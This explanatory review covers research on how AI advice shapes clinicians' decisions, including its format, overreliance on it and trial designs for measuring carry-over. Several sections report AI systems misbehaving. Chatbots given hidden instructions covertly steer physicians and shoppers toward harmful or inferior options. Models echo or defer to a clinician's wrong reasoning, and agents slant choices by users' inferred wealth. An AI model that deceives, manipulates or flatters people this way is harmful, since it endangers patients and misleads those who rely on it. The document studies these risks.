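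The physicians copied some bad advice. They chose exactly the recommended plan 26.8% of the time with advice and 8.0% without it, and this increase was not significantly smaller when the plan was poor. Their adaptation made up for this overreliance, but a study that recorded only whether they followed the recommendation would have missed the adaptation.

The looser formats did not make the physicians more discerning. Those given several options to consider chose one of them 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.6% without advice, and showed no sign of distinguishing good lists from poor ones. Some complained about receiving opposing recommendations with similar confidence. Poor advice about which treatments to avoid also misled physicians. The share choosing one of those treatments fell from 15.5% to 4.1%, so some gave up a good plan because the software had listed it as dangerous.

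Adapting the advice helped here because a good plan was often close to the poor recommendation, but adaptation does not always protect against bad advice. If the best plan lies in the opposite direction, a doctor who moves partway towards the recommendation ends up further from the best plan. Someone who wanted to increase the use of a drug could exploit this by recommending more of it than they expected doctors to accept.

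### A list of diagnoses or a chain of reasoning

Spitzer and colleagues found a similar problem with lists in radiology. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups and gave them 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI. The other groups saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

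| What the radiologist saw | Accuracy compared with no AI | Answers matching a right AI diagnosis | Answers matching a wrong AI diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | +5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | +2.5 | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. For the list, the figures refer to the first diagnosis listed. Only the improvement with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

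Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five possible diagnoses may lead doctors to settle on one too early, because the list looks complete and they stop thinking of a sixth. Doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid this mistake. Step-by-step reasoning gives them something to check, and in this experiment the explanation contained an error whenever the reasoning led to a wrong diagnosis.

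The format also changed how often GPT-4 was right. Its diagnosis was correct in 80% of cases with step-by-step reasoning, 75% with a single diagnosis and 65% for the first item on the list. GPT-4 therefore failed on different cases in each format, and some of the wrong answers in the table may have been harder to recognise than others. When Spitzer and colleagues included only cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, doctors' accuracy was 94.0% with reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the single diagnosis, so the advantage of reasoning disappeared. This check leaves out the cases where the format mattered most, and another analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's errors still favoured reasoning. Even so, part of the benefit probably came from better advice rather than better judgement of it.

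Spitzer and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of Xu and colleagues, whose physicians gained least from written explanations. One possible reason is that Spitzer's radiologists read the reasoning GPT-4 produced on the way to its diagnosis, while Xu's physicians read a defence of a diagnosis that another program had already made. Another is that the radiologists were working in their own field. But as Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge, a model's step-by-step reasoning may not show what led it to its answer.

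### Commands and flags

The wording of advice also affects whether people follow it. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam et al., 2022) asked clinicians and members of the public whether to send medical help or the police to a man in a mental health crisis. Without advice, the man's race and religion did not affect their decisions. The study then added advice from a deliberately biased language model. Both groups chose the police more often for African American and Muslim men when the advice was worded as an instruction, but not when it only flagged a risk of violence.

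This appears to contradict the sepsis experiment, where the most direct advice gave the best results. But participants choosing between police and medical help had no similar option to switch to, so they could not adapt a command they doubted. The flag described the patient and left the participant to decide what to do, whereas both kinds of list told the physician which treatments to consider or avoid.

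### Which effects depend on the doctor and the case?

Whether doctors see the advice before or after making their own judgement has the most consistent effect on how often they agree with it, but there is little evidence from practising clinicians. Fogliato and colleagues found that this effect was minimal for critical or life-threatening findings, so radiologists may be more careful to judge for themselves when a mistake could kill.

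The effect of an explanation depends more on who reads it. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, the written explanation was the most helpful format for the public and the least helpful for physicians, though the evidence that it increased the harm from wrong advice is clear only for the public. A hospital cannot assume that everyone with a medical degree will respond like an expert. However, Spitzer and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning tended to work better than the list for practising radiologists, whether they had more or less than 12 years' experience.

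The effect of offering one option or several depends on the case. In a straightforward case of sepsis, the doctor can already follow guidelines, and Sivaraman and colleagues expect advice in any format to make little difference. In a hard case, the doctor has more reason to look at the advice, but the software is also more likely to be wrong. Xu and colleagues found that their software did better than people when signs of disease were subtle, but worse when symptoms were atypical or the image contained something unexpected.

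## What happens when a chatbot is instructed to mislead doctors?

In most experiments on wrong advice, the software gave its answer once and the doctor accepted or rejected it. A chatbot can also reply to the doctor's doubts. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when someone uses that ability to mislead doctors. The researchers gave 225 physicians from 42 countries anonymised cases from neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with strokes, head injuries and other brain emergencies. The physicians, who came from eight disciplines but shared expertise in this field, made a series of decisions about diagnosis and treatment with a chatbot's help.

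Each physician used the same language model under two instructions. The researchers told the model to steer the physician towards the correct option in the aligned condition and towards a harmful one in the adversarial condition. Experts had agreed on which options were correct and which were harmful. The physicians did not know what the instructions were or that they differed.

| | Aligned chatbot | Adversarial chatbot |
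|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Other decisions | 15% | 26% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

The percentages come from 2,485 decisions for which the chatbot had a target, about 11 per physician. After statistical adjustment, the steering effect was 47 percentage points (95% confidence interval 43 to 51). Correct decisions fell by 58 points, so most of them were replaced by the specific harmful decision the chatbot was promoting. If the chatbot had only confused the physicians, their mistakes would have been more varied.

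Thirty-five physicians made no harmful decision with the adversarial chatbot. If every physician had faced the same 49% risk on each of five or six decisions, only about five would have avoided harm throughout by chance. Some physicians therefore probably resisted better than others, or decisions within the same case tended to have the same outcome. Barrit and colleagues found no clear sign that clinical experience protected physicians. This contrasts with the mammography experiment, where very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions much better than beginners, and with the primary care physicians who seemed to resist poor advice about skin conditions.

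Only two physicians suspected systematic steering or manipulation. Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with the adversarial chatbot, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. The other 49 noticed something odd, though perhaps only after the decision.

### What the 47 points compare

Like the Pakistani trial, this experiment compared bad advice with good advice, so the 47-point difference in harmful decisions combines the harm the adversarial chatbot caused with the harm the aligned one prevented. If physicians working alone would have made the harmful choice 10% of the time, for example, the adversarial chatbot raised that rate by 39 points and the aligned one lowered it by 8. If they would have made the correct choice 60% of the time, the adversarial chatbot lowered that rate by 35 points and the aligned one raised it by 23, which together make up the 58-point difference in correct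 decisions. The true split is unknown because the study's abstract reports no rates for unaided physicians. However, the adversarial chatbot's effect would be small only if unaided specialists made harmful decisions at an implausibly high rate.

Testing every physician in both conditions lets each one serve as their own comparison. But a physician who had just received good help from the aligned chatbot might trust the adversarial one more. A physician who met the adversarial chatbot first might become warier, or might carry a false belief into the next case. The abstract does not report the order of the conditions or any test for such carry-over. It also does not describe how the researchers told participants about the deception afterwards, which matters because physicians go on to treat real patients.

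### Hidden aims outside medicine

Members of the public are also easy to steer in this way. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to one of three chatbot advisers. One was neutral, one had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option, and one had the same kind of instruction plus established psychological tactics. Each participant faced three everyday problems, either purchases, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medicine, or personal troubles, such as a quarrel with a close friend. They rated four options, talked with the adviser for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. Afterwards the researchers told participants the purpose of the study and which option had been best.

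*PNAS* published the study in September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the two misaligned advisers raised the share of people who preferred an inferior option by up to 38 percentage points for purchases and up to 20 for personal troubles. For purchases, 97.5% of participants called the neutral adviser helpful, compared with 86.8% for the adviser with a hidden aim and 78.9% for the one that also used tactics. A hospital that surveyed its doctors' satisfaction with a chatbot could easily miss a difference this large.

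The psychological tactics did not reliably increase the effect, but they may have made the adviser easier to detect. Without being asked, 28.9% of the people who discussed purchases with it mentioned possible ulterior motives, compared with 13.2% for the adviser that had only a hidden aim and none for the neutral one. The rates for the two advisers with hidden aims are far higher than among the physicians in the study by Barrit and colleagues. A doctor discussing a brain haemorrhage has little reason to expect the sales talk that shoppers expect. The participants' choices were hypothetical, and the advisers had the participants' personality profiles, which a clinical chatbot would not normally have.

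The Google DeepMind experiments by Akbulut and colleagues had weaker results for health. The 3,189 people in the health experiments chose a concern (sleep, digestion or inflammation) and compared two invented supplements for it. One worked better but carried more risk of side effects. Two groups talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to promote one of the supplements. For one group, the researchers also told it to use manipulative tactics, and for the other they told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. A third group read cards with invented customer reviews favouring one supplement.

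The following shares are for people who began on the opposite side from the one the cards or the model promoted.

| Subject | Switched after reading cards | Switched after talking to a model with a hidden goal | Switched when the model also had instructions to use manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

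In health, only the model told to use manipulative tactics made significantly more people switch than the cards did. The other model may have done worse than the cards, and it was significantly less effective at strengthening people's existing preferences. Neither model significantly changed what participants did. In all three groups, about a fifth asked to consult a health adviser, and about a tenth gave up part of their bonus to try the supplement.

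These results do not show that people resist manipulation about health. The cards were also slanted, so the experiment measured what conversation added to one-sided reading, and the health cards were unusually persuasive. Participants also rated the model's knowledge of health at about 3 out of 5, compared with more than 4 for finance and policy. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training on health may have made it repetitive and dull. The physicians in the neurocritical care experiment may simply have used a chatbot that was better at conversation.

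People in India responded differently from people in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, although not always in the same direction. An average over physicians from 42 countries could hide such differences.

### Did dialogue do more harm than fixed advice?

Barrit and colleagues found a very large fall in accuracy, but some experiments with fixed advice produced raw gaps almost as large or larger.

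| Experiment | Form of the advice | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrit and colleagues | Dialogue | 83% | 25% | 58 points |
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists | Fixed | 80% | 20% | 60 |
| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists | Fixed | 82% | 46% | 37 |
| Chanda and colleagues | Fixed | 90% | 34% | 56 |
| Küper and colleagues | Fixed | 70% | 44% | 27 |

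In the last two experiments, the software tended to be wrong on the harder cases. Allowing for that, the gap falls to about 35 points for Chanda and colleagues and 10 for Küper and colleagues. In the randomised trial from Pakistan, the gap was roughly 28 points on the cases with planted errors. Barrit and colleagues also randomised, so the cases should have been about equally hard in both conditions. On this fairer comparison, the adversarial chatbot did more damage than most fixed advice, though perhaps no more than wrong suggestions did to inexperienced radiologists.

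The most obvious reason for the difference is that a chatbot can adapt to objections. If a doctor rejects its recommendation because of the patient's blood pressure, it can offer a reason why the blood pressure does not matter in this case, which a printed recommendation cannot do. In the simulated intensive-care ward, by contrast, a nurse who argued for unsafe advice from a fixed script changed the physician's mind only 5% of the time.

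But nobody knows how much adaptation contributed, because the physicians in the study by Barrit and colleagues talked with a chatbot in both conditions. The DeepMind experiments compared dialogue with fixed text, and dialogue added a great deal in finance and little or nothing in health. A convincing conversation also doesn't always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), people decided on a donation after talking with a chatbot, talking with another person, or receiving no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, yet donations did not differ between the groups. If some conversations encouraged giving and others discouraged it, the effects could have cancelled out in the average.

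The links between decisions may have mattered as much as the arguing. A physician who accepts a wrong diagnosis will find the treatment for it reasonable, so one successful deception can lead to several harmful decisions. This cannot happen in experiments where each answer is independent of the others. These links would also help explain why more physicians than expected made no harmful decisions.

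Errors chosen to be believable are also harder to reject than random ones. Neurocritical care offers many such errors. For example, lowering blood pressure quickly can help a patient with bleeding in the brain but harm one with a blocked artery. The physicians in the simulated ward stopped most unsafe recommendations, but those recommendations involved extreme doses. Good writing can also make a false claim believable. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in which polished but fabricated research abstracts persuaded acute care doctors that they should act on them. Still, plausibility is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the errors in the Pakistani trial were also subtle and seem to have done about half as much damage.

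The cases may also have been so hard that many physicians had no firm view of their own, but difficulty alone does not make doctors follow advice. The cases in the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues were also hard, yet fixed advice raised the share of physicians who chose exactly the recommended plan by only 19 points. The comparison is loose, because those physicians had many treatments to choose from and nobody was trying to persuade them to choose the worst one.

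Finally, an experiment can deprive doctors of the ways they normally check advice. In a hospital, a doctor can examine the patient again, look up a dose or ask a colleague. Some physicians in the simulated ward responded to unsafe recommendations by asking for a senior colleague's opinion. The doctors in Pakistan could use their usual reference sources, which may be one reason they did better. In their policy experiments, by contrast, the DeepMind researchers prevented participants from leaving the browser window, because a quick search would have revealed that the charities were invented. If the physicians in Barrit and colleagues' study could consult only the chatbot, the 49% figure is too high for a ward where doctors check advice, but perhaps not for a doctor working alone at night.

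The most likely explanation seems to be that the chatbot adapted to the doctors' replies and the options it promoted were believable, but this is a guess. To test it, researchers would have to promote the same harmful options to one group of doctors in dialogue and to another in fixed text, and let half of each group look things up.

### When the doctor makes the first mistake

A chatbot can mislead doctors even without being instructed to. Doctors often tell a chatbot what they already think, and if they are wrong, the chatbot may repeat their mistake as if it were an independent conclusion.

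Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model first listed possible diagnoses and next steps from the case description alone. It then received the same description with a simulated clinician's reasoning and an instruction to do its own analysis. When the reasoning was good, the share of runs in which at least three of the model's diagnoses matched the clinician's rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. For next steps, the share rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

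Seeing a clinician's list that contained the correct diagnosis made the models 20.4 percentage points more likely to include it, though some of this gain was probably copying. When the researchers left the correct diagnosis out of the clinician's list, the models became on average 5.4 points less likely to include it than when they worked alone. The drop varied widely between models. GPT-4o, an older model, lost 29.8 points, while one version of Gemini 3 Pro lost nothing.

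The misleading clinician also proposed steps that could hurt the patient, and expert clinicians graded the potential harm. Over 20 runs of each case, the average model repeated 58% of the mildly harmful steps at least some of the time, and 32% of those that could cause death. It repeated far fewer steps consistently, with only 5% of the potentially fatal ones appearing in more than half of the runs. However, a doctor usually asks only once and has no way of knowing whether the answer she received repeats a harmful step.

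Models may also abandon a correct answer when a clinician argues for a wrong one. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, gave three models 308 exam-style questions and then challenged their answers. When the challenge included a plausible but invented argument, the models replaced about 30% of their correct answers with the wrong answer it supported. An opinion stated without an argument had much less effect, and the effect depended on who gave it. When a clinician's answer differed from its own, Claude Sonnet 5 switched to it 3.5% of the time if the clinician was a medical student and 14.4% of the time if the clinician was a specialist. Telling the model that the physician had been right in nine out of nine earlier cases, none of which it had seen, raised the rate from 4.1% to 16.6%.

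A senior doctor may therefore get agreement most easily, even when she is wrong. Suppose the doctor treating the 71-year-old man blames his confusion on pneumonia, but the warfarin has caused bleeding in his brain. She tells the chatbot that he has pneumonia with confusion and asks for a plan. It gives a sensible plan for pneumonia that does not mention a brain scan. She takes this as a second opinion, although it rests mostly on her own diagnosis.

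Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on a probability, shows how much the mistake inflates the doctor's confidence. Say she is 60% sure of her explanation, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. An independent adviser agrees with her 90% of the time when she is right and 20% of the time when she is wrong. Agreement multiplies the odds by 90/20, or 4.5, which should leave her 87% sure. A chatbot that echoes her agrees 95% of the time when she is right and 85% when she is wrong. Its agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.12, which should leave her 63% sure. If she treats the echo as an independent opinion, she will be 24 points too confident and may decide not to order the scan.

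Lopez and colleagues also found strong echoing when they gave GPT-4o real clinicians' reasoning from an earlier study in which the clinicians worked with AI. Both this study and the one by Zhu and colleagues measured what the models wrote but not what doctors did next, so it is unknown how often an echo makes a doctor more committed to a mistake.

### From the experiment to chatbots in use

In the neurocritical care experiment, the chatbot misled physicians because the researchers had told it to. The experiment doesn't show that any other medical chatbot has a hidden instruction like this. With the aligned instruction, the same model led to harmful decisions only 2% of the time. Ordinary AI help can also make care safer. Wu and colleagues found that AI assistance reduced harm in the randomised part of their study, with 101 attending physicians.

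The 49% harmful-decision rate is also a poor forecast of what a commercial sponsor would achieve. The adversarial chatbot tried to steer doctors toward harm whenever it had a target, which would soon injure patients and prompt an investigation. A company like the opioid maker that paid for alerts wants sales, and would do better to promote an acceptable drug in cases where doctors could reasonably decide either way.

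Such steering might succeed even more often. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists did not know this, and the agent made only honest arguments. The specialists chose the favoured option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They were not doctors and no patient was at risk, but many choices between drugs are also choices between defensible options.

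Advice can also be slanted without a hidden instruction. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Mireshghallah, 2026) tested 13 AI agents that could see a user's emails and personal profile while choosing flights, health insurance or graduate programmes. Eight systematically picked more expensive options for wealthier users who had made the same request as others, and some still acted on inferred wealth when the user had asked for the cheapest option. The experiments did not cover treatment advice, but a clinical chatbot that can read the whole patient record might similarly infer which drugs a patient can afford. An inspector who read only the chatbot's instructions would not detect this.

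## How can the direct effect of advice be separated from a change in belief?

Suppose a hospital gives its doctors a chatbot that favours a newer blood thinner over warfarin. One doctor asks it about a patient with an irregular heartbeat, reads that the newer drug suits people with weak kidneys, and prescribes it. She consults the chatbot about her next 18 patients too. When the twentieth arrives, the chatbot is down, and she prescribes the newer drug anyway.

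The direct effect of advice on this last decision is zero, because she saw no advice about this patient. But earlier advice may still have influenced her, since she might have chosen warfarin if she had never used the chatbot. Any such influence of earlier advice on later decisions is called carry-over, whether it works through belief, habit or skill. If the chatbot had been working that day, she would have read a recommendation for a drug she already favoured, and the direct effect would have been mixed with carry-over.

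A hospital that discovers its chatbot's advice is slanted can end the direct effect by switching the chatbot off, but the change in doctors' beliefs may persist. To measure how much influence would remain, researchers have to compare doctors with different histories of advice, as well as cases with and without advice.

### Four effects

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines four effects of advice on doctors who see a series of cases. Each effect compares the average result on the same case, say the twentieth, under two patterns of advice. In the table, Y(earlier, now) is that average result. The first entry shows whether the doctors had advice on all their earlier cases (1) or none (0), and the second shows whether they have it on this one.

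| Effect | Symbol | Comparison | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | τ | Advice on every case, against never | Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) |
| Immediate | δ | Advice for the first time now, against never | Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0) |
| Habituation | Δ | Advice on every case, against for the first time now | Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) |
| Skilling | λ | Advice on every earlier case but not now, against never | Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) |

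The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects:

τ = δ + Δ

This follows because Y(0, 1) cancels out when δ and Δ are added. Most trials are implicitly designed to measure the global effect, since a hospital wants to know what would happen if it gave the software to everyone. But the same global effect can call for different responses. If advice makes decisions worse at first and better with practice, doctors need training before they use the software on patients. If it helps at first but the benefit then shrinks, doctors may have stopped checking the advice or started to ignore it. The numbers cannot show which of these happened, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing the doctors as well.

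The skilling effect takes its name from trials that measure the quality of decisions. In these trials, a negative value indicates deskilling, meaning that doctors perform worse unaided after a period of working with assistance, while a positive value means that they learned something from the software. If researchers instead measure how often doctors choose the target option, λ measures any steering that remains once the advice is gone.

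A withdrawal test estimates λ. Researchers remove the advice after a period of use and compare the doctors' decisions with those of doctors who never had it. Without the second group, researchers could only compare each doctor's unaided decisions before and after using the chatbot, and they might mistake the effect of a new guideline issued in the meantime for carry-over.

### A worked example

The numbers in this illustration are invented. The chatbot recommends the newer blood thinner for every patient, and researchers record how often doctors choose it on their twentieth case.

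| Doctor's history | Share choosing the newer drug |
|---|---|
| Never had the advice | 20% |
| Has it today for the first time | 32% |
| Has had it throughout | 45% |
| Had it for 19 cases, but not today | 28% |

The global effect is 45 − 20 = 25 percentage points, the sum of an immediate effect of 32 − 20 = 12 points and a habituation effect of 45 − 32 = 13 points. The skilling effect, the steering that persists without advice, is 28 − 20 = 8 points.

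Habituation therefore has two parts. Eight of its 13 points persist when the chatbot is off, and the other 5 appear only when it is on. The total splits as follows:

25 = 12 immediate + 8 persisting + 5 extra deference

The last 5 points reflect regular users' stronger response to the advice itself. Today's recommendation adds 12 points among newcomers (from 20% to 32%) but 17 among regular users (from 28% to 45%). If the hospital switched the chatbot off, the regular users' rate would fall 17 points to 28%, which is still above the 20% rate among doctors who never used it.

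The 5 points are less certain than the other figures because they depend on how one measures a response. The advice multiplies the rate by 1.6 in both groups, so a researcher who compared ratios would find no extra deference among regular users. However, advice can only change the decisions of doctors who would otherwise have chosen something else. Among those doctors, it changed the decisions of at least 12 of every 80 newcomers (15%) and 17 of every 72 regular users (24%). This seems the better comparison for judging deference, and it suggests that the regular users did defer more.

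The smaller parts also require more doctors to detect. If each doctor makes one decision, researchers would need about 440 doctors in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting the 8 persisting points at the usual 5% significance level. To detect the 5 points of extra deference, they would need about 2,600 doctors in each of four groups.

Comparing the twentieth case with the first would not be enough to measure habituation. Suppose the global effect was 9 points on the first case and 25 on the twentieth. The growth of 16 points has two sources:

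τ₂₀ − τ₁ = (δ₂₀ − δ₁) + Δ₂₀

On the first case, no doctor has received earlier advice, so the global and immediate effects are both 9 points. By the twentieth case, the immediate effect is 12 points, so 3 points of the 16-point increase arose because doctors new to the advice respond more strongly, perhaps because the clinic has become busier. The remaining 13 points are habituation. To separate the two, the trial must include doctors who first receive the advice on the twentieth case.

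### A trial with staggered starts and stops

Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial that creates all four histories. It randomly assigns doctors to groups, one of which has advice on every case and another of which never has it. Some groups start without advice and receive it from the second case, the third case and so on, while others start with advice and lose it at different points. The design is a version of the "stepped wedge" trial already used in hospitals, in which sites adopt a new practice one after another. Wang and Baiocchi call theirs a double wedge because it staggers the stops as well as the starts.

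The same doctor can serve in several comparisons. A doctor who loses the advice on the fifteenth case counts as a regular user until then, and helps to estimate λ on that case. A doctor who first receives the advice on the fifteenth case counts as never exposed until then, and helps to estimate δ on that case.

Wang and Baiocchi also calculate how many doctors to put in each group to minimize the largest possible total error across all four effects. For a trial with five cases per doctor, their formula assigns roughly 15% of the doctors to never having advice, 12% to always having it, 42% to the groups that start late and 30% to the groups that stop early.

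The estimates are unbiased only under certain assumptions:

- The doctors do not influence one another. If a doctor with the chatbot tells a colleague without it how good the newer drug is, the comparison group has received the advice second-hand.
- Doctors do not change their behaviour in anticipation. A doctor who knows that she will lose the chatbot next week might start practising without it.
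- The advice affects patients only through the doctor's decision. This matters when researchers measure patients' health, but not when they measure the decision itself.
- Assignment to the groups is random.

The software must also stay the same throughout the trial and give a single recommendation for a simple decision. This rules out most chatbots, whose answers depend on the question and may adapt to the user. Wang and Baiocchi think the same concepts apply to language models, but leave open how to define the effects when both the doctor and the software are changing. In the worked example, the researchers could keep the chatbot unchanged and give every doctor the same written recommendation, but would then be testing something less like a chatbot.

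The main drawback of the staggered trial is that it needs many doctors. With T cases per doctor, the trial has 2T groups, so it needs at least 2T doctors to put one in each group, or 40 doctors for 20 cases. A useful trial needs many more. Wang and Baiocchi simulated doctors who agreed with the advice more often the more they had used it, and compared their staggered trial with one that randomises each case separately. If long exposure made doctors 20 percentage points more likely to agree, the staggered trial estimated the global effect more accurately once it had about 175 doctors. It needed about 833 doctors if the increase was 10 points and 3,678 if it was 5.

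Few trials are close to that size. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of decision-making with algorithmic advice, 149 of them in medicine, and the median number of participants across all 274 was 89. Only 51 (19%) examined whether the effect changed with repeated exposure or lingered afterwards, although every trial gave at least some participants advice more than once. An AI tool searched for the trials and did the first data extraction, and a single researcher checked the results, so the count may be slightly off.

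A hospital that only wants to measure the global effect can run a simpler trial, giving half the doctors advice on every case and the other half none. Every case from every doctor then counts toward the main comparison. In the worked example, this trial would measure the 25-point effect but could not show that 8 of those points would remain after the chatbot was removed.

Talk between colleagues is harder to deal with. Researchers can assign whole hospitals or wards to the different schedules, so that doctors who work together have the same history. But a schedule that needed at least 40 doctors would then need at least 40 hospitals or wards.

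### Why randomising each patient misleads

A cheaper method is to choose at random, for each patient, whether the doctor gets advice. The same doctor then decides some cases with advice and others without, so her skill and habits affect both groups of patients equally. Wang and Baiocchi found 52 trials that randomised individual decisions.

The unadvised patients see a doctor who has already learned from the advised ones, a problem researchers call contamination. In the worked example, suppose a doctor who has advice on half her cases develops half of each long-term effect. She would choose the newer drug for 24% of her unadvised patients, halfway between 20% and 28%, and for 38.5% of her advised patients, halfway between 32% and 45%. The trial would report a difference of 14.5 points, although the true global effect is 25 points.

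A longer trial would not solve this. Even if the long-term effects developed fully, the measured difference would be 17 points (45% versus 28%). The persisting 8 points raise the rate in both groups of patients, so they cancel out. The trial would therefore understate the influence of a company whose chatbot had changed what doctors believe about its drug.

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, show that the advised cases can also mislead. People like to decide consistently, so a doctor who sees advice on only some cases may pay it less attention than one who always sees it. In one of their models, the chance that a decision-maker follows advice she disagrees with is:

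b + a × share of earlier cases with advice

Here b is a doctor's willingness to follow the advice before she has any experience of it, and a is the most that exposure can add. Suppose b is 20%, a is 40 percentage points, and doctors would prescribe a drug 50 points more often if they always followed the advice. Two trials can then provide advice for the same number of patients but measure different effects. In the first, one doctor has advice on every case and another has none. The doctor with advice follows it 60% of the time, so the measured effect is 60% × 50 = 30 points. In the second, both doctors have advice on half their cases and each follows it 40% of the time, so the measured effect is 40% × 50 = 20 points.

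The trial can also overstate the effect. Doctors with limited time may respond less as high-risk warnings accumulate. If so, a doctor who sees warnings for only half her patients is more responsive than she would be in normal use.

For trials that measure correct decisions, Wang and Baiocchi derive the size of the error. If growing exposure makes doctors agree with the advice more often, a long trial that randomises each case misses the global effect by:

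(1 − p) × (2μ − 1) × β

Here p is the share of cases with advice, μ is the share of advice that is right, and β is how much long exposure raises the chance of agreement. With advice on half the cases, 80% of it right, and a β of 20 points, the trial understates the benefit by 0.5 × 0.6 × 20 = 6 points. If only 30% of the advice is right, the formula gives −4, so the trial understates the harm by 4 points. This calculation assumes that advice doesn't affect decisions on unadvised cases, so contamination of the controls would be an additional problem.

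### Can a trial test for contamination?

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known test, in which one Wisconsin judge decided whether to release people after arrest. Court staff gave the judge a risk score and a recommendation when the case number was even and withheld them when it was odd. Across 1,891 cases, the advice had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

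That could mean that the judge did not find the advice useful, or had settled on one way of deciding and applied it to every case. Imai and colleagues therefore tested whether decisions changed when more of the previous hearing day's cases had come with advice. They found no significant effect (P = 0.71) but warned that the test was weak. It had about an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was large enough to multiply the odds of a harsher decision by about 2.7.

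Raji and Liu's more fundamental objection is that the test can't detect a judge's response to the overall share of cases with advice. The test measures the influence of particular earlier cases by reshuffling which ones had advice. But roughly half the cases have advice in any reshuffling, so if the judge responds to that overall share, the influence is almost the same on every case after the first few. A larger trial with the same judge would have the same problem. Raji and Liu recommend randomising at the level of the decision-maker too, so that some people see the advice much more often than others.

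They also reused the court data to simulate several judges who responded more to advice the more of it they saw. Giving these judges different shares of the advice changed the estimated effect by up to ten times for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. The simulation shows how much the design could matter if judges behave this way, but not that the real judge did.

Another check is whether the effect of advice changes as clinicians see more of it. In *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, alerts prompted clinicians to stop certain drugs in patients with acute kidney injury. The researchers worried that clinicians would apply what they learned from the alerts to patients without one, which would shrink the difference between the groups. The effect of the alerts did not change significantly with how long they had been active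 in a hospital (P = 0.51) or with how many a clinician had already seen (P = 0.48).

This is mildly reassuring, but a stable difference does not rule out carry-over. Suppose the 8 persisting points in the worked example developed without any extra deference. The rate would rise from 20% to 28% for unadvised patients and from 32% to 40% for advised ones, and the difference would stay at 12 points. To detect a parallel rise, researchers need a comparison from outside the trial. The kidney researchers had planned to use patients from before the alerts, but the trial took place during the COVID-19 pandemic and its patients were sicker. A bad outcome occurred in 26.8% of controls and 16.8% of earlier patients, so the researchers could not learn much about contamination from the comparison.

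Many researchers avoid the problem by randomising doctors instead of individual patients. *A pragmatic parallel arm randomized-controlled trial*, a protocol for testing messages about antipsychotic drugs in older patients, keeps each physician in the same group for the whole study. *From assessment to improvement of elderly care in general practice*, another protocol, gives a safety reason for randomising doctors. A doctor who has seen an alert for one patient may assume that the next patient, who has no alert, doesn't have the condition. Mammogram readers seem to have made this mistake when the software left cancers unmarked. If doctors see alerts for only some of their patients, the control patients may therefore get worse care than patients whose doctors never had the software.

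### Is it belief, habit or lost skill?

A well-run withdrawal test would show that the 8 points persist, but not why. The doctor may now believe that the newer drug is better for patients with weak kidneys. She may order it out of habit, without believing this. Or she may be out of practice at weighing strokes against bleeding, and fall back on a familiar choice in hard cases.

These explanations have different remedies. Accurate information might correct a false belief but would do little about a habit, where changing the order screen might work better. A doctor who has lost a skill needs practice. The antipsychotic protocol mixes causes together when it describes a physician who learns from the intervention that ordering these drugs is "wrong and/or difficult". A physician who thinks the drugs are wrong has changed her view of the medicine, but one who finds them difficult to order may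 only be avoiding the pop-up.

Researchers can look for patterns that the explanations do not share.

| Likely cause | Choices without advice | The doctor's estimates of benefit and risk | After accurate information about the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief about the drug | More use wherever the belief applies, including in unfamiliar cases | Shifted in the drug's favour | Most of the difference disappears |
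| Habit | More use mainly in familiar cases and on the familiar screen | Little changed | Most of the difference remains |
| Lost skill | More mistakes, including some against the drug | Less accurate in both directions | Some of the difference remains, especially in hard cases |

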